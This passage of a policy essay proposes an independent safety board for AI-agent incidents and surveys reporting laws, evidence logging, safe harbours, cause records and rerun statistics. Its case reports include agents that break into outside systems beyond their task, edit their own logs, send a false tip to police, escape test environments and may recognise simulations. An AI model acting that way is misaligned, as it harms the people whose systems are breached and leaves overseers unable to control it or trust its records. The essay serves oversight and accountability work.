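Organisational causes are common in NTSB reports, but a developer is also badly placed to investigate its own management. Anthropic listed checks that it and its partner could have made before the tests, but did not explain why neither had made them. An outside investigator would ask who was responsible for checking the connection, how much time they had, and whether anyone had raised the problem before.

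The origin of the behaviour is even harder to establish. Anthropic examined its training and found no single root cause, though biased reasoning had generally declined in its newer models. Outsiders cannot tell whether no such cause exists or the company missed it. METR has called for independent inquiries into what drives such conduct and how training produces it. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reports that experts want a federal agency to investigate. At OpenAI, the agreed scope excluded training, so only the company can determine what role training played in the Hugging Face attack.

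## What standards the investigation of AI-caused incidents would need

OpenAI was able to keep its training out of the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach because it had invited the investigators and agreed the terms with them. Ford had no such choice with the NTSB. Developers of AI agents have some legal duties after an incident, but these are mostly duties to report it, and the thresholds for reporting are high.

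### What the law requires now

The main reporting duties in early December 2026 are:

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law, if a high-risk system led to it | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Applies since 2 August 2026, but the requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
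| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models that pose systemic risk | 2 to 15 days for a first report | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

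High-risk systems under the EU Act are safety components of regulated products, or systems for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt point out in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but not necessarily as high-risk ones. Providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the code of practice sets out how. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which is not in the Act's own list of harms.

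California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. Two require a death or injury, caused either by unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or by loss of control of a model. Another requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The last requires no harm and applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such deception.

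New York had planned a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, according to Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires a yearly independent audit. All three states require reports, but LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that the laws do not specify what investigation follows or what evidence developers must keep.

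In September 2026 GovAI recommended seven changes to the state and EU rules:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent's actions to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
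6. Try out safe harbours, which limit a company's legal exposure, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan fixes, follow up on whether they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

### A trigger that includes near misses and internal use

A reporting rule limited to incidents that caused harm would have excluded the 2005 near-collision at Rosslyn, even though that incident led Washington Metro engineers to develop a test that would have caught the fault at Fort Totten.

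Article 73 is a rule of that kind. It also covers only systems on the EU market, so an agent in a developer's own test falls outside it. California's rule does include one kind of event that precedes harm, but GovAI reports that state officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the threshold. The attack therefore created no duty to report in California, where OpenAI is based.

A better trigger already exists in ten voluntary practices that three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published in October 2026 for companies that train or evaluate advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as a significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's controls, during development, evaluation or use, whether or not it affects an outsider. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably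 foreseeable or imminent risk of one. (The agencies call AI "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term.)

The definition also covers an agent that exploits a misconfiguration introduced by human error, such as the open internet connection in the break-ins by Anthropic's models. It excludes actions that an attacker directed, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. This exclusion is sensible for sorting incidents, because a hijacked agent calls for different defences from one that exceeds its task unprompted. Investigators should still ask why the agent followed the hidden instructions, for the same reason that the ATSB asked why the Qantas computers accepted a false angle.

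Even a broad trigger does little if the developer does not notice the event. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of Services Australia, a government agency, in June 2026, but OpenAI did not learn of it until August. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, Australia's prime minister said that the company notified him only on 10 September, through a general government email inbox. Reporting deadlines generally run from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a strict deadline could have shortened the delay in notifying the government but not the delay in discovering the breach.

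Developers should therefore also be required to look for incidents, and outsiders should have a way to report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The federal practices call for companies to open a channel for such reports. If the Philadelphia police had known where to report a suspicious tip, Anthropic might have learned of its model's false tip before late September.

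### An investigator the developer cannot turn away

Wijk and colleagues had to agree on their questions with OpenAI, and Anthropic used its own model to search its own transcripts. Neither arrangement gives an investigator the control over the evidence that ICAO requires after an air crash. GovAI notes that OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but EU rules do not require an independent external investigation. The yearly audit in Illinois is independent, but an auditor who visits on a schedule is unlikely to reconstruct a particular incident.

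Britain has legislated for something closer to a safety board, though only for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving. They can enter premises and compel people to provide information, but their role does not include establishing blame or liability. In 2025 the government planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027. The Act would not cover the two Fords because their drivers had to watch the road.

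In the United States, experts called in September for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents, arguing that "luck is no substitute for the law", Common Dreams reported. Later that month Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson describes a board much like the NTSB. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses, employ engineers and forensic experts, and examine near misses and gaps in regulation. It would work separately from enforcement and would not assign legal fault.

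The bill's main weakness is its narrow scope. The board would examine only hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The attack on Hugging Face might not qualify, because Hugging Face is a private company. The visa applications might not qualify either, because they reached a federal website but compromised nothing. The October definition of a control incident would cover both cases.

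A separate bill with support from both parties would create a cyber and AI review board (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The article, published on 18 November, also covers proposals for safeguards on the government's own AI agents. Both bills were still proposals in early December.

Whichever body Congress chooses would need the power to run the product again under conditions the body sets, a power transport boards rarely use. A subpoena for transcripts would not have let investigators query the research model that OpenAI had made inaccessible. The body would need an order to keep the model usable and access to machines that can run it, probably the developer's.

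### Evidence that survives until someone needs it

On the Cambrian line, staff deleted the most useful evidence within hours because nobody had told them to keep it. Ford's module in San Antonio saved nothing. An AI developer has much better means of recording what its agents do, but it has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong. Investigators would need at least:

- **The model version**, with its settings, in a form that somebody can run again.
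- **The instructions**, from both the developer and the user, including what they said about the limits of the task.
- **The inputs**, such as web pages and the output of other programs, as the model received them. A live page may have changed by the next day.
- **The actions**, with times: commands, uses of other software, messages to other agents, and anything the agent wrote to or read from its stored memory.
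- **The configuration**, meaning which permissions, network connections and safeguards were on.

Investigations would also need organisational records. Sidhu and colleagues list documented safeguards, assumptions about risk, and records of who approved what. These could show why neither Anthropic nor its partner had checked the connection, a question Anthropic left open.

The agents should not be able to edit the log, as some of OpenAI's agents did. According to Hoefer, the federal practices call for tamper-resistant logs and for companies to preserve evidence, reconstruct what agents did and analyse root causes. In November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed evidence collection as an area for future work, so more detailed guidance may follow.

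The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. For *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues consulted 23 experts on reporting attacks against agents. They object that the Act does not prescribe log fields for an agent's tool use, memory or delegated tasks, and warn that six months may pass before anyone recognises a slow compromise. Anthropic's experience supports the warning, since its staff did not find the January 2026 incident until August, when a company keeping logs for only six months could already have deleted the transcript. The EU has also postponed the logging rules, along with other requirements for high-risk systems.

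Rules for developers do not cover agents that people run on their own computers. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If such a worm escaped, developers might have no log of what it did, and investigators would have to rely on evidence from the victims' machines. This is one reason Matias and Zhang want independent incident reporting that extends beyond the largest developers.

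### Protection for candid reports

A useful incident report explains what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer observes that the same report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies that expect this will tend to write less, or have lawyers write the report.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting companies from legal liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a bond in advance and get it back in stages as long as they participate in good faith. A bond could help with voluntary schemes, which the most secretive companies otherwise have the least reason to join.

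A safe harbour should probably be narrow. It could follow the American rule on NTSB reports and protect the analysis, the interviews and the fact that a company came forward, but let the victim obtain the logs and sue. If it protected the incident itself, a developer could escape liability for a break-in by reporting it promptly. Markey's bill would stop the board from assigning fault, but a court could still use the board's work to do so unless the law prevented it.

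### Tracked fixes and published findings

After the Rosslyn incident, WMATA issued the right test, but its technicians did not know about it. Somebody outside the organisation needs to check whether a recommendation worked. ORR did this for the Cambrian line until 2024, and NHTSA is doing it for Waymo's school bus recall.

AI developers announce their own fixes, and outsiders can rarely check them. Federal agencies recommend that companies verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work. They also want executives involved in decisions to restart a project, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. These are good internal rules, but a public board could also require companies to answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days, as ICAO requires of states, and publish the answers.

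Publication matters because other developers may have the same fault. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and plans to issue anonymised, aggregated summaries from 2027. A yearly total of "loss of control" incidents would be of little use to another developer, just as an ATSB category is of little use to an aircraft designer. Sharing information publicly is the last of the ten federal practices, and GovAI criticises the EU regime for not requiring developers to share lessons routinely.

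Some redaction is reasonable, but readers need to know where it occurred and whether it changed the findings. METR was free to disclose both in one of its reviews of Anthropic.

### A cause record with five fields

A published report can still be hard to find once it is filed under a code, and public collections of AI incidents have not solved this problem. The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, some for causes and some for harms, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole database. They also point out that a scheme based on technology goes out of date quickly, because one designed before today's language models would now put most incidents under "other".

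A short record with one field for each part of the system would avoid some of these problems. Here is how it might look for the San Antonio crash:

| Field | Entry | Certainty | In the NTSB's statement of cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a lit motorway at night. | Known, but no record of what the camera and radar detected | Yes, as a contributing factor |
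| Model decision | The car did not request emergency braking. | Known from other modules, but the reason is uncertain | Yes, as an "inability" to detect and respond |
| Surrounding software | The cruise control did not slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph. The attention timer restarted after a 0.2-second glance at the road. | Known | Neither rule appears |
| Human role | The driver looked at the central screen for four of the last five seconds and did not brake or steer. | Known | Yes, as the main cause |
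| Organisation | Ford chose both software rules and left the driver as the only reliable protection against a stopped car at that speed. | Known | No |

"Model decision" here means whatever the automated system chose to do, whether a trained model or a fixed rule made the choice. "Surrounding software" means the programs that limit, monitor or carry out that choice. The boundary is not always clear. The 65 mph rule was arguably the decision itself, since it determined in advance that the cruise control would not slow down. Whichever field a coder chose for the rule, it would still be recorded and a researcher could find it.

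Coders should have to fill in every field, with separate entries for "no problem found" and "not known". The NTSB's current codes lack the first. Sidhu and colleagues describe another scheme that already marks each label as "known" or "potential". The certainty column serves the same purpose and would keep readers from mistaking a guess about a model's reasoning for a measurement.

Investigators would not need to rank the fields. A researcher could search the third field for every crash in which driver-monitoring software played a part, even those where the board had named the driver first. For Anthropic's break-ins, investigators would not have to choose between "misconfiguration" and "misalignment". They would record the false statement about internet access under input, the continued attack under model decision and the open connection under surrounding software.

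Coders would still disagree about some entries, as Holloway and Johnson's analysts did about design. Two people could fill in the record separately for a sample of incidents and publish how often they differed. The record should supplement the existing categories rather than replace them, so that accident counts remain comparable with those of earlier years.

### How many times to rerun a model

To fill in the model decision field, investigators can rerun the model from the same point and see how often it makes the same choice. A few runs are enough to detect common behaviour but not rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, the chance that the behaviour appears in none of *n* independent runs is 0.99ⁿ. This first falls below 5% when *n* is 299, so investigators need 299 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

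| Share of runs with the behaviour | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The UK AI Security Institute did 43 runs of its cybersecurity test on Mythos 5, enough to reveal conduct that occurred in nine of them. Behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs would have had only about a 35% chance of appearing. A large developer could still encounter such behaviour often, since it would occur about 1,400 times in 141,006 test runs, the number Anthropic searched in July.

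If the behaviour does not appear in 299 runs, it could still exist, but its rate is probably below 1%. This calculation assumes that the runs are independent. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged messages, so 700 of them were not 700 independent tests of the model. The reruns must also resemble the original incident, which is difficult when a model may recognise a reconstruction as a simulation.

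Reruns can also show whether something contributed. Imagine that a model attacks a real system in 60 of 100 runs when its instructions wrongly say it has no internet access, and in 6 of 100 when the instructions are correct. Correcting them removes nine in ten attacks, so the false statement probably contributed to any particular one. If the number fell only to 30, the correction would remove half, which is less than the 66% that the ATSB means by "probably". (This assumes that correct instructions never provoke an attack that would not otherwise have happened.)

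Investigators have to compare how often the behaviour occurs before and after they change something, because the rate after the change can mislead on its own. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of runs whatever the instructions say, it probably won't occur in the next run even if nothing is changed. Read literally, the ATSB's definition would then make anything the investigators changed a contributing factor. Aircraft investigators seldom face this problem because the software they examine usually behaves the same way each time.

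The method can also test a fix. After a developer retrains a model, an outside team could repeat the original scenario 299 times and publish how often the failure recurred. This would be expensive for long tasks, so a board would have to reserve it for serious cases.

### Objections to an AI safety board

There may be too many incidents to investigate each one fully. Johnson reports that many of the companies' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes from test environments may have occurred in the summer of 2026. Transport boards are already selective about what they investigate, and an AI board could require a brief report of every near miss but fully investigate only a few. It could also group events that share a model and a fault, so that 20 visa applications became one case. The cut-off for a full investigation would be somewhat arbitrary, as ICAO's weight limit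 for near misses is.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publication. The Indonesian report on Lion Air Flight 610 gives the speed at which MCAS moved the stabiliser, and the NTSB published the rule that stopped Ford's cruise control from slowing for stationary vehicles. Neither disclosure revealed the whole product to competitors. Investigators of AI incidents would need to publish how a system failed, which seldom requires releasing the weights or the full training data.

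Security is a harder problem, because a detailed account of how an agent broke into a system is also a guide for the next attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn of attacks on the reporting infrastructure. A board could delay publication until the affected organisations had repaired their systems, and put the most dangerous details in a restricted annex. It could leave raw transcripts with the developer under a preservation order and copy only what it needed, to avoid collecting records of thousands of successful break-ins in one government database. Some findings would still have to stay secret for a long time, and the public would have to trust the board about them.

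The people who understand these models best mostly work for the companies that build them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments struggle to provide the expertise and money needed to oversee agents. Johnson reports that critics also fault OpenAI and Anthropic for relying on a few little-known organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, rather than established incident response firms. Transport boards have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The NTSB's party system is a workable answer, under which the developer's engineers would help only to establish the facts. The board would still need enough experts of its own to notice a misleading answer. RAIB's inspectors could ask Hitachi for further tests only because they understood what the first tests had left out.

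This dependence is worse when there are millions of transcripts, because people cannot read them all. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test. The federal practices include a warning against relying solely on such monitors. As a compromise, investigators could reasonably search the transcripts with a model from a different developer and have people read a random sample of those it did not flag.

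Finally, there is no agreed method for explaining why a model made a particular choice, and the model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide. But boards can reach useful findings without a complete explanation, as the ATSB did about the Qantas algorithm without learning what had triggered the data unit's fault. Reruns can show that changing the instructions or the training makes the conduct rarer, even if they don't show how the model works inside. If the choice remains unexplained, the board should record the reason as "not known", and it can still make recommendations about the open connection and the missing supervision.
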